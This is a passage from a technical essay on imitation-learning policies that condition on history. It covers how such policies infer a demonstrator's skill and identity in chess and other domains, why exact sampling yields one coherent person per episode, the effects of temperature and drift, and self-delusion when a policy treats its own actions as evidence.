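The moves of one game alone reduce the error by about a third. The remaining error is 239 points, a gap at which the stronger player has an expected score of 0.80. An estimate this rough will usually separate a beginner from an expert, but not two ordinary club players. Karvonen's probe reduced the error by a similar proportion, from a baseline of 215 points to 150. The comparison is loose because the baselines and the range of players differ, but it suggests that a network trained only to predict moves may learn about as much about skill as one trained to estimate it.

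The table also shows how much accuracy depends on what the policy can observe. Clock times cut the error by another 57 points and help most in fast games, but Karvonen's models never received them. In ultrabullet, the network's estimates from moves alone were worse than guessing the mean rating, so it was not extracting all the information it could from the moves.

These estimates use both players' moves. Chess sites usually pair people of similar strength, so Black's moves are also evidence of White's skill. A policy trained on such games may learn this connection and use it even when its opponent is a chess engine or a much weaker player.

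The network estimates a rating after every move, but these estimates are not a reliable measure of how fast a policy infers skill, because the network reads each game both forwards and backwards. In one game, White put a knight where a bishop could take it for nothing, and White's estimated rating fell only from 1255 to 1241. The estimate before this blunder already depended on the moves that came after it. A policy in the middle of a game has only the moves so far, so its estimate could change by much more or much less.

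Rare types, such as very strong players, are hard to infer. In a bullet game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network's final estimates were 1459 and 1460, close to the mean of the dataset. Omori and Tadepalli note that the dataset has few examples of such players. A rare type starts with a low weight, and the network may also have learned too little about how such players move.

### Recognising a particular player

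Recognising an individual takes much more play. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network that converts each game into a list of 512 numbers and averages the lists from many games by one player. To identify an unknown player, it compares the average from 100 of their games with the average from 100 other games by each candidate.

| Candidates | Part of each game | Players identified correctly |
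|---|---|---|
| 2,844 active players | Whole game | 98% |
| 2,844 active players | From move 15 | 86% |
| 41,184 players | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | From move 15 | 31% |

The first two results are for players whose games were not in the network's training data. A random guess among 2,844 candidates would be right 0.04% of the time.

Openings account for much of this. A much simpler method using only five moves per game identified 93% of players from their opening moves, but just 24% from the five moves after the opening phase. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games as White by first move, king's pawn or queen's pawn. On average, the two sets of one player's games were as far apart as the games of two different people. So the network identifies players partly by their opening repertoire, and a player who changes openings becomes much harder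 to identify.

The network doesn't need differences in skill to identify players. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited the pool to players rated close to 1900, it identified 92.6% of them. The smaller pool made the task easier, but ratings could hardly have helped the network tell these players apart.

Accuracy rose steeply over the first games, was reasonable with ten games per player, and began to level off at around 50. Even with this special training, a single game is therefore a poor basis for identifying a player among thousands.

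An ordinary policy may not recognise players as well as this network. Training rewarded the network for grouping games by the same person, using labels that showed which games belonged together. A policy trained by behaviour cloning gets no such labels, and training rewards it for recognising a player only if that improves its predictions.

### What is it worth to know the player?

Carlson (2026) measured that gain in *Matilda*. The model starts from a version of the Chessformer network that receives both players' ratings and the recent positions, and it adds a list of 32 numbers for each player. Carlson fitted each list to that player's past games, then compared it with a generic list on later games.

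Among players rated above 2500, the personal list reduced the log loss by 0.41% but barely changed how often the most probable move was the right one. For players rated between 1000 and 2500, it reduced the log loss by 1.10%, with the largest reduction for the weakest players. Most of the benefit for strong players came in the opening, and it disappeared when a player had less than ten seconds left.

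If Carlson's losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.41% comes to about 0.006 bits per move. By a rough estimate, it would then take about 670 moves, or 17 games, to be 95% sure that a strong player is a given individual and not a typical player with the same rating. Thirty-two numbers can't capture everything about a person's play, so an ideal observer would need fewer games, but one game would still rarely be enough.

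Carlson also fitted lists for new players from only their first few moves, and tested them on the rest.

| Moves used to fit the player's list | Change in log loss against the generic list |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79% worse |
| About 60 | No change |
| 100 | 0.29% better |
| 500 | 0.94% better |

Fitting the list to only ten moves made predictions worse than the generic prediction, because the list reflected accidents of those moves as if they were the player's habits. Fitting broke even at about 60 moves, which is less than two full games. An ideal Bayesian policy wouldn't have this early loss on average, since it would stay close to the generic prediction until it had enough evidence.

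Most of the delay disappeared when Carlson started from the average list for players in the same 250-point rating band. Predictions improved by 0.81% before any fitting and by 0.83% after ten moves, nearly as much as after 500 moves from the generic start. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of knowing the player comes from a correction that suits everyone at about that level, and that personal habits add less than the first figures imply.

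In other work, personal habits improved prediction more, but learning them took far more data. Carlson reports that an earlier method, which retrained a whole network for each player, predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of that player's moves. It needed at least 5,000 games per player and was ineffective at around 1,000. If learning habits this way takes thousands of games, three earlier moves are unlikely to have revealed enough of them to produce the 1.4-point gain in the Chessformer test. This is another reason to think the gain came mostly from plans.

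Maia4All, the system presented in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), lowers the requirement to about 20 games, according to Carlson. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) explains that Maia4All is first trained on a set of prototype players, with around 2,500 games each. A second network then matches the new player to these prototypes, and the match provides a starting point for the individual model. Because Maia4All has already learned how players vary, it needs the 20 games only to determine which prototypes the new player resembles and how the player differs from them.

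A history-conditioned policy trained on thousands of people could in principle use the same shortcut, since it only has to find the mixture of familiar types that fits the current player.

### Unlabelled episodes and evidence outside chess

Most recordings of people driving, handling objects or playing video games have no labels identifying the person. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) tested whether networks can recover identities from such recordings, assuming only that one fixed policy produced each episode.

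Kang and Narasimhan's method trains one shared network to predict actions from states, and gives each training episode its own code of 64 numbers that adjusts the network. For a new episode, they freeze the network and search for the code that best explains the recorded actions. They compared this with more conventional networks that compute a code from up to 16 past states and actions and then predict the next action. These closely resemble an ordinary history-conditioned policy. The researchers used the true identities only after training, to test whether a linear probe could read them from the codes.

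The clearest evidence about people comes from Formula 1. With 21 drivers, guessing would identify the right one 4.8% of the time. When the networks were trained on other circuits and tested on Monaco, the fitted codes identified the driver in 19% of cases, compared with 15% for the best conventional network. When the networks were trained on Monaco and tested elsewhere, the fitted codes identified the driver in only 5.3% of cases, about the level of chance. The circuit was also easier to identify from the codes than the driver.

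So some information about the driver carries over to a new circuit, but it is weak. Part of it may come from the car, since teams race different cars and a network that identified the car would have narrowed the choice to that team's two drivers.

For chess, the conventional networks did better than the fitted codes. It is unclear by how much, because the paper gives two accuracies for the best network, about 70% and 49%, on what appears to be the same test. The results for people controlling robot arms are even less consistent, with one method scoring 100% in one place and 50% in another, and are too uncertain to show whether a robot policy recognises its demonstrators.

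Artificial agents are easier to tell apart. Kang and Narasimhan used simulated one-legged robots at different stages of training, from beginners to experts. On the standard recordings, all four main methods identified the policy perfectly. Robots at different stages often reach different states, so a network can recognise an expert from the states it reaches without learning how it acts. On longer and harder recordings, designed to weaken this clue, the fitted codes still scored 100%, while the conventional networks fell to between 50% and 76%.

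To imitate someone in a new situation, a network must have learned how that person's actions depend on the state. It can name people accurately without having learned this. For example, it might identify a driver because that driver appears in the data mostly at one circuit, which doesn't help it drive like them anywhere else.

There is also a little evidence from writing. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports that the Maia4All approach also works for modelling individuals' writing styles with language models. This system was again designed to adapt to individuals, rather than to infer the author merely by predicting text.

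### What can one episode reveal?

A typical chess game gives a policy a few dozen decisions by each player. That is enough for a useful estimate of strength, with an average error of about 240 points when only the moves are available. The difference between very weak and very strong play could plausibly show within 10 or 20 moves, but that figure comes from the calculation, since no experiment described here has tracked a policy's estimate from move to move. Identifying one player among thousands usually takes tens of games.

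But a single episode may be enough to identify someone in a small group of demonstrators, for example if five people recorded all the data for a robot and one of them always approaches the object from the left. The same can happen in a large group when someone does something very rare, such as playing an opening that nobody else uses. Otherwise, the best prediction after one episode will combine the habits of many people of roughly the right skill.

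There is less evidence for policies trained from video. None of the work covered here has probed VPT, P2P or a similar policy for the player's skill, or measured how its predictions change after good and bad play. Such a policy receives many more frames than a chess policy receives moves, but the frames add less information than their number suggests. P2P's history covers ten seconds, or 200 frames, and a player who holds down one key for two seconds makes only one decision in 40 frames. But a single fall into an easily avoided pit could reveal more about skill than several seconds of ordinary running.

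## Does acting from such a policy produce one coherent person?

When a policy acts, there is no player to identify, because the actions in its history are its own. If it predicts perfectly, it still produces only episodes that a single demonstrator could have played, rather than a patchwork in which a novice's early jump is followed by an expert's clean one. Each episode occurs exactly as often as it would if demonstrators were playing.

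### Why the actions add up to one person's episode

The proof assumes that the predictions are exact, that the history covers the whole episode so far, and that the program draws each action with exactly the predicted probability. It also assumes that the demonstrators had no information about the world that the policy lacks.

Let L_z(h) be the probability that a person of type z would take all the actions in the history h, given what they saw. It is the product of that person's probabilities for each action in turn. Let p(z) be the type's share of the data, and let M(h) be the average of L_z(h) over all types, weighted by those shares:

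M(h) = Σ_z p(z) × L_z(h)

By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(z | h) is p(z) × L_z(h) / M(h). If we put this into the mixture formula, the predicted probability of the next action a becomes a ratio:

P(a | h) = Σ_z p(z) × L_z(h) × π_z(a | h) / M(h) = M(h, a) / M(h)

Here M(h, a) is the same average after a has joined the history. Now multiply these ratios over the T actions of an episode. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and the first denominator is 1 because no actions have happened yet. Only the last numerator remains:

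P(a₁ | h₁) × P(a₂ | h₂) × … × P(a_T | h_T) = Σ_z p(z) × L_z(whole episode)

The right-hand side describes picking one person at random, in proportion to their share of the data, and letting them play the whole episode. The game responds in the same way whoever acts, so the probabilities of its responses multiply both sides by the same factor. Each episode is therefore equally likely under the two procedures, and each type of person appears as often as in the data.

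In the earlier example, novices blunder on 20% of their moves and experts on 2%. The policy blunders on its first move with probability 11%, and after a first blunder it blunders again with probability 18.4%, so it opens with two blunders in 2.02% of games. Picking a novice or an expert with equal probability and having that player make both moves gives the same rate, 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.20² = 2.02%. A policy that ignored the history would open with two blunders in only 1.21% of games.

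The network doesn't have to settle on one person at the start. Andreas points out that a language model begins with no fixed set of beliefs, and that information about the author enters the text at random, word by word. The later text is still constrained as if there had been an author all along.

The result implies that an ideal policy plays like an expert or like a beginner throughout an episode, though its skill can change from one episode to the next. If half the recorded games are by novices, it plays like a novice in about half of its own games. This consistency doesn't raise its average performance, which equals that of the average demonstrator.

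### Ten junctions

Suppose half the drivers in a dataset always turn left and the other half always turn right. A trip has ten junctions that all look the same.

Suppose half the drivers being imitated turn left at all ten junctions of a trip, and the other half turn right at all ten. A memoryless policy turns left with probability ½ at every junction, so on average only 2 in 1,024 of its trips look like a real driver's. A history-conditioned policy also turns left with probability ½ at the first junction. After that, only one kind of driver fits the history, so the policy turns the same way at the other nine. All of its trips are consistent, and on average half of them go left.

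The memoryless policy predicts the first turn as well as a policy with memory does, and its overall share of left turns is correct. It gets only the correlation between turns wrong.

Andreas's invented encyclopedia is nearly the same experiment. If the A-type and B-type authors' sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap, a generator that ignored what it had already written would draw all ten propositions in an article from a single set about 0.2% of the time. The trained network did so 64% of the time, close to the 67% that exact sampling would give. The small shortfall could be chance, or the network may occasionally have included a proposition from the other set, since just one would disqualify an article.

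### The posterior has no average drift

As the policy plays, its posterior moves up and down, but under exact sampling the average change is zero:

Σ_a P(a | h) × p(z | h, a) = Σ_a p(z | h) × π_z(a | h) = p(z | h)

The first step uses Bayes' rule, whose denominator, P(a | h), cancels. The second holds because each person's action probabilities add up to 1. The result is the martingale property again, for the posterior instead of the forecast.

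In the chess example, the probability of "novice" therefore stays at 50% on average, but in each long enough game it ends close to 0% or 100%, with half of the games ending at each. After an opening blunder, 91% of games continue as a novice's and 9% as an expert's. Exact sampling therefore turns some early blunders into a whole game of weak play, but only as often as in the games people played.

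The property depends on the policy drawing the actions. When a real expert is playing, the posterior for "expert" rises on average.

### Tests of the martingale property

No study covered here has run this test on a policy trained on human play, but several have run it on language models. Falck and colleagues concluded overall that these models are not Bayesian, though their results depended heavily on the length of the run. They gave each model 50 results from a biased coin and had it generate more. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 flips.

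Falck and colleagues point out that small errors would produce this pattern. If a model departs from the ideal with probability p at each step, the probability of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. When p is 1%, this probability is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found drift at the start of the run. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context, and recorded its exact probabilities for each option. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They note that settling is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove one.

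The early drift lowered accuracy on a test of common sense. The model got 78% of questions right when asked once, but only 50% when its answer came from one of these unaided sequences. Starting the sequence with five independently drawn answers brought the figure back to 78%. The two studies may be consistent, since the coin experiment began with 50 observations and the question experiment with none. A policy at the start of an episode also has no observations.

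More recent models can update their beliefs much better when they have time to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on tasks such as classifying fictional proteins from a series of measurements. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed exact posteriors in the simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they came close even where no exact formula exists. However, these models worked out and stated their beliefs, while a policy that chooses a key press twenty times a second has to update within a single prediction.

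### A window shorter than the episode

In the ten-junction example, a policy that remembers only its last turn is as consistent as one that remembers all of them, because one turn identifies the driver. A policy needs a longer memory when the drivers' habits are weaker. Suppose instead that each driver turns their preferred way at 90% of junctions. The table shows how often all ten turns go the same way.

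| Who is driving | Drivers who never vary | Drivers who keep to their side 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A real driver | 100% | 35% |
| Policy with the full history | 100% | 35% |
| Policy that sees only its last turn | 100% | 17% |
| Memoryless policy | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The policy with the short window repeats its last turn 82% of the time, which is the best prediction from that evidence. On a trip of 100 junctions, a real driver turns the same way about 90 times. The policy changes direction every five or six junctions, so over a short stretch it looks like a driver with a preference, but over the whole trip it makes roughly as many left turns as right turns.

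A clean move is weak evidence of a player's skill. A game-playing policy with a ten-second memory, such as P2P, could therefore drift between skill levels over an hour, unless the screen shows some record of how well the game has gone.

One remedy is to always keep a description of the person in the input. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained language models on transcripts of real judges, school board members and councillors, then simulated whole meetings. The models received only the last 1,024 tokens of discussion, plus a prompt describing each speaker. They used separate classifiers to check whether each remark sounded like the intended person, and the classifiers accepted 51% to 61% of the trained models' remarks. That rate changed by 2 to 14 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a meeting, so the speakers stayed similarly recognisable. Merrill and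 Srivastava always included the description, so we don't know how much of this stability came from it.

### Choosing the likeliest action

Designers often alter the sampling, usually with a temperature, T. The program raises each predicted probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at temperatures near 0 the program nearly always selects the most likely action.

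At T = 0.5, the chess policy's chance of an opening blunder falls from 11% to 1.5%, below the experts' 2%. Even a policy that was certain it was continuing a novice's game would blunder on only 5.9% of moves instead of 20%. In this example, any blunder rate below about 8% makes the history look more like an expert's as the game goes on, so the posterior drifts towards "expert", and the policy plays better than any of the people it learned from.

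In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games in which no player was rated above a set limit, and measured the models' strength against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player in their training games. At a temperature of 1, they didn't exceed their limits.

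Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, so the good move is often the most common one even when few players find it reliably. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. Zhang and colleagues also prove that unaltered sampling can't beat the best demonstrator if, as a simplification, a new demonstrator is drawn at random for each position. The whole-episode result implies the same limit, because an average over people can't exceed the best of them.

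A chess model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves were less varied, and they measured slightly less variety in common positions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say a model can surpass its sources by removing their errors, which they call skill denoising, by selecting among their skills, or by generalising from them.

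Always picking the most likely action works like a majority vote, which removes a mistake only when a minority of players make it. At the ledge described earlier, 59% of all players jump too early, so a memoryless policy that picks actions this way jumps too early every time.

Such a vote can also produce behaviour that matches no real person. Suppose three chess players each have two of these three habits: castling early, trading queens and advancing the rook's pawn. No two players have the same pair. A policy that ignored the history and took the majority choice each time would have all three habits, unlike any of the players. Once a history-conditioned policy has castled early and traded queens, only one player fits the history, and that player doesn't advance the rook's pawn. So with a full history, a low temperature mostly removes people's randomness and is much less likely to combine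 the habits of different people.

Always picking the likeliest action does change whose behaviour the policy reproduces, however. If 60% of the drivers always turn left, the policy turns left on every trip. Each trip is coherent, but the policy never imitates the other 40% of drivers.

### Small errors and changing players

Real networks only approximate the best prediction, and their errors add up. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two ways of producing whole episodes is the sum of the expected divergences at each action. If a policy's predictions fall short by 0.001 bits per action, the total over a chess game with 40 moves per player is 0.04 bits, too little to notice. With the same shortfall, a video-game policy that acts 20 times a second accumulates 12 bits in ten minutes, which would let an ideal observer tell a real person's play from the policy's with odds of about 4,000 to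 1 on average. By this measure, imitating a person coherently is far harder through a long video game than through a game of chess.

People can also learn, get tired or hand the controls to someone else during an episode. Kang and Narasimhan exclude such cases by assuming one fixed policy per episode. The whole-episode proof can include them if we let a type describe a change in behaviour, such as "plays badly for ten minutes and then improves". The policy would then improve partway through an episode as often as people do.

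Edited video is more of a problem because a recording can join clips by different players, which teaches the policy that the player may change at any moment. Suppose this happens with probability c before each action. The best predictor then multiplies its posterior over players by 1 − c and adds c times their original shares, so older evidence gradually loses weight. With c at 2%, evidence from 50 actions ago has lost about two-thirds of its weight. A policy trained on such video would switch from imitating one player to another in the middle of an episode, even if it predicted perfectly.

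### Simulating whole experiments

The most direct evidence comes from psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict people's choices, using data from 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Like a history-conditioned policy, Centaur receives the participant's earlier choices and their results as text.

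Binz and colleagues then let Centaur take part in some of the experiments, with its own choices in the history. In the horizon task, where participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 and people averaged 52.8, with almost the same spread of scores.

The two-step task is a better test of coherence because it distinguishes people who repeat whatever was rewarded from people who work out how their first choice leads to the later reward. Some of Centaur's runs followed the first strategy throughout, some followed the second and some mixed them. The distribution of runs between the two strategies had two peaks, as it does among people. If Centaur had chosen again at each step which kind of person to imitate, most runs would have fallen between the peaks. This is good evidence that it can keep to one person's strategy for a whole experiment.

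Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur behaved much less like a person. In their main test, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 of the 100 trials. Centaur predicted people's choices in this task better than the original Llama model did. But when it played on its own, it switched only weakly to the better machine, and Llama's switch was more lifelike. In some runs Centaur chose the same machine almost from start to finish, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Namazova and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the temperature setting can't explain this.

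A low prediction error on people's histories doesn't guarantee realistic episodes when a model makes its own choices. For example, a model that simply repeats the last choice most of the time predicts a sensible player quite well, because sensible players rarely switch machines. But when it plays on its own, it tends to stick with one machine even after that machine stops paying.

A run that never switches is coherent, and a few real participants probably press only one button. Under exact sampling, such runs would be as common as such participants. Namazova and colleagues show selected runs and don't compare the two frequencies. They also tested Centaur's predictions in this task on choices generated by a simple learning model, not on people's choices. Centaur's weak switching on average is therefore stronger evidence against it than the runs that never switch.

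The two groups disagree about Centaur's behaviour on the horizon task. Binz and colleagues report that its scores and exploration were human-like. Namazova and colleagues report that its choices, unlike people's, didn't respond to the number of trials remaining or improve over those trials. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since two players can earn similar totals with different patterns of choices.

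*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with matched human participants who revised their opinions. Some models differed significantly from the people and others didn't. The paper suggests that such errors could compound from step to step in longer simulations, an effect it calls simulation drift.

### Persona drift in long conversations

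A language model can also drift from the persona that its instructions assign to it. To measure this, *SPASM* (2026) describes asking the model the same questions about the persona before every turn and comparing its answers with those it gave before the conversation began. The questions are put to the model in a separate copy of the conversation so that they can't influence what follows.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suggested that the model attends less to the opening instruction as the conversation grows. They tested Llama 2 70B, so the eight-round figure may not apply to current models.

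In a more recent study, the topic of a conversation mattered more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in the activations of three models that tracks how closely each model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed within their normal range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

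The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model seems to be responding to each new message more than slowly losing its character.

The mixture formula offers a possible explanation. A game responds to everyone alike, but people speak differently to a therapist than to a programmer, so their messages are evidence about whom they are addressing. Even an exact predictor would revise its estimate of who is replying after an emotional message.

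Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, also found that the other speaker affects a model's replies. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region specific to that model, as measured by text similarity, with or without assigned sides. When two different models debated, each pulled the other away from its region. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

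Developers had already trained most of these models to play one assistant character, so the studies show how stable that character is. They are only indirect evidence about a policy that imitates many people and has no assigned character.

### Consistent style and consistent aims

A person's style shows in nearly everything they do, including their choice of words and how they move the mouse, while their aims show in how actions far apart in time fit together. A Minecraft player who gathers wood for ten minutes may be planning a house or a boat, and most key presses would be the same either way.

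An exact predictor reproduces both a person's style and their aim, because it reproduces whole episodes. An approximate predictor will probably learn style first, since style improves almost every prediction a little, while the aim may matter only at a few moments and so contribute little to the training loss. A policy could then move like the same person for an hour while abandoning one project after another.

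Merrill and Srivastava found some evidence of this gap in simulated meetings. They scored how much the speakers sounded like themselves and how well the speakers' votes matched the positions they had taken. The figures below are for models that also received labels for actions such as proposing a motion.

| Model | Remarks that sound like the speaker, before and after training | Match between stance and vote, before and after training |
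|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% → 53% | 0.89 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% → 59% | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36% → 61% | 0.67 → 0.59 |

Training made all three models sound much more like the real officials, but their votes matched their stated positions less well. The margins of error on the voting scores are large, and the GPT model's score rose slightly without the action labels. The table still gives reason not to judge coherence by style alone.

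A policy asked to act as people did in successful episodes may not pursue one consistent aim, even if its predictions are exact. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The demonstrators choose at random, so only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two-thirds of the winners therefore start with a heart, so a policy that imitates the winners will usually start with one too.

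A policy that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, and wins two-thirds of its games overall. When it starts with a diamond, it plays two more and wins, as every winner who started with a diamond did. It could win every game by always starting with a diamond, but it chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the other two.

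## When does a policy go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence?

The proof that a policy acts like one person throughout an episode assumed that the demonstrators knew nothing about the world that the policy doesn't know. Demonstrators often know more. A player may remember from an earlier session which chest holds the key, and a driver may see a cyclist whom the car's camera misses. Such a person's actions are evidence about the world as well as about the person. A policy trained on these actions learns to use this evidence, and it still treats the actions in its history as evidence about the world when they are its own and carry no such information.

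In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a policy forms a false belief about the world because of its own actions.

### A prize, a frog and an expert who knows

In the paper's smallest example, one of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network learns from recordings of which box the expert chose and what was inside.

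The network predicts the expert as accurately as its information allows. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert has chosen box 1, the network predicts a prize with certainty, and a prize always appears.

Now the network acts in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and its history then looks the same as it did after the expert chose that box. The network therefore predicts a prize with certainty again, although half the time the box contains the frog. If the frog does appear, the history matches nothing in the recordings. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and training has not determined what the network will do next.

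Douglas and colleagues built a larger version with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings are the same in every game, the other five vary, and the recorded experts know them all. When an expert flips one of those five, it always ends up in the right position, so a policy that has only guessed at them still predicts that the lock will open. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger network or more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the prediction is already correct for the experts.

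### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose a farmer notices that the lawn sprinkler ran for ten minutes today. This is evidence about the season, since sprinklers run more in dry months. If the farmer switches the sprinkler on for ten minutes, its running is not evidence about the season. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a sprinkler to explain the difference between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on an event means treating it as evidence about its causes, while intervening means bringing it about regardless of its usual causes. The notation for an intervention is do(a).

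Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1 over all values of θ. Intervening drops the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true, but keeps the evidence from what happened afterwards. In the box example, an agent that intervenes still gives each arrangement a 50% probability after making its choice. If it then sees a frog, it correctly concludes that the prize is in the other box.

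Which formula is right depends on what causes what. If the host waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the recordings would be identical, but the agent would be right to expect a prize, because its choice would determine where the prize is. The recordings alone therefore aren't enough to tell which formula to use.

### Five slot machines and a noisy expert

The boxes are an extreme case, because the expert never errs and the game ends after one choice. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the other four 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent knows all these numbers, but not which arm is best.

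Each arm starts with a 20% chance of being the best. The agent pulls one at random and gets no reward. The table shows the calculation for both kinds of update.

| After one unrewarded pull | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the pulled arm | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each other arm | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Probability that the pulled arm is best | 0.15 / 0.45 = 33% | 0.25 / 3.25 = 7.7% |
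| Probability of pulling it again | 27% | 14% |

The unrewarded pull should lower the arm's probability of being best, and it does when the policy treats the pull as an intervention. When the policy conditions on the pull as evidence, that probability rises from 20% to 33%. This happens because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a pull is only three times as likely to go unrewarded if the arm isn't the best. Each unrewarded pull therefore doubles the arm's odds against any other arm, so even an arm that never gave a reward would look better with every pull.

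Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. In two of the three conditioning runs, the agent settled on a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled the same arm 19 times, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In all three intervention runs, the agent tried several arms and then found the best one. Six runs are too few to estimate how often each method fails, but the arithmetic shows why the failures occur.

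At each step, the agent that intervenes in effect samples one arm from its current posterior and acts as the expert would if that arm were the best. This is Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for such problems. Once the agent is certain which arm is best, it still pulls that arm only 60% of the time, so it does no better than the expert.

### When the hidden factor is the person

A policy that imitates many people would lose the coherence derived in the previous section if it always treated its own past actions as interventions rather than as evidence.

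Let z again be the type of demonstrator, and suppose the game responds in the same way to everyone. The probability of an observation then depends on the action but not on z. After one action and one observation, the two updates are

p(z | a, o) ∝ p(z) × π_z(a | s) × P(o | a)

p(z | do(a), o) ∝ p(z) × P(o | a)

In the second line, P(o | a) is the same for every type, so it disappears when we rescale, and p(z | do(a), o) = p(z). The same happens at every later step. However long the episode, the posterior over demonstrators stays at its starting value, and the policy's next action has the probability

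Σ_z p(z) × π_z(a | s)

This is the same as drawing a new person for every action. In the example with novices and experts, the policy would blunder on 11% of its moves, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It would ignore even the missing piece on the board, which a memoryless policy can use.

Conditioning on its own actions doesn't give the policy a false belief in this case. After an opening blunder, the policy assigns a higher probability to another blunder, and this prediction is accurate because the policy samples its next move from it. No fact about the board contradicts its estimate that the player is probably a novice, because there is no real player whose skill it could misjudge. The agent with the boxes can be wrong, because its prediction of a prize doesn't affect what is in the box.

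So a policy should condition on its own actions to stay consistent with one person, but treat them as interventions when it estimates facts about the world. Douglas and colleagues treat the two cases as variants of one problem, but the failures of identity they describe arise when someone asks the policy for successful play, as in the game with diamonds and hearts, and not in ordinary sampling without such a request.

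An agent that can't stay consistent with its own past can fail at its task, as a robot experiment shows. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to carry a brick to the centre of a table, withdraw, and then return the brick to the side it came from. With only four past observations, the policy couldn't tell which stage it was in. It switched between carrying the brick in and carrying it back, and these jerky movements caused collisions and failed grasps. When the robot pushed a block instead, the same short history was enough to complete the movements, because the pusher's position relative to the block showed which way to push. The hidden factor here was the demonstrator's current intention, but choosing a new person to imitate for every action would have much the same effect.

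### Experts who know more

In real recordings, both kinds of hidden factor usually occur together. Suppose a path in a game forks and one branch leads into a pit. Which branch varies from game to game, and the screen doesn't show it. Half the players are experts who know the safe side from a map and always take it. The other half are novices who choose at random. The policy has no map, so it also chooses at random and goes left.

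| The policy's estimate | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Left is safe, before the outcome | 75% | 50% |
| The player is a novice, after a fall | 100% | 50% |
| The player is a novice, after a safe passage | 33% | 50% |

The 75% figure is a self-delusion, since the true probability is 50%. The same error distorts the policy's estimate of who is playing. Only a quarter of the recorded players fall, all of them novices. The policy falls half the time because it lacks the map, and each fall makes "novice" certain. Averaged over both outcomes, the probability of "novice" rises from 50% to 67%. The policy would then play the rest of the game like a novice in two-thirds of its games, although novices played only half of the recorded ones. When the demonstrators know only what the policy knows, the posterior does not drift on average. Here, missing information lowers the policy's estimate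 of the player's skill, which is one way into the novice lock-in that the next section examines.

In principle a policy can avoid both errors. It draws a type of person z once, at the start of the episode, and keeps it. It then updates its estimate of θ from observations only, and chooses each action with probability

Σ_θ p(θ | do(past actions), observations) × π_z(a | s, θ)

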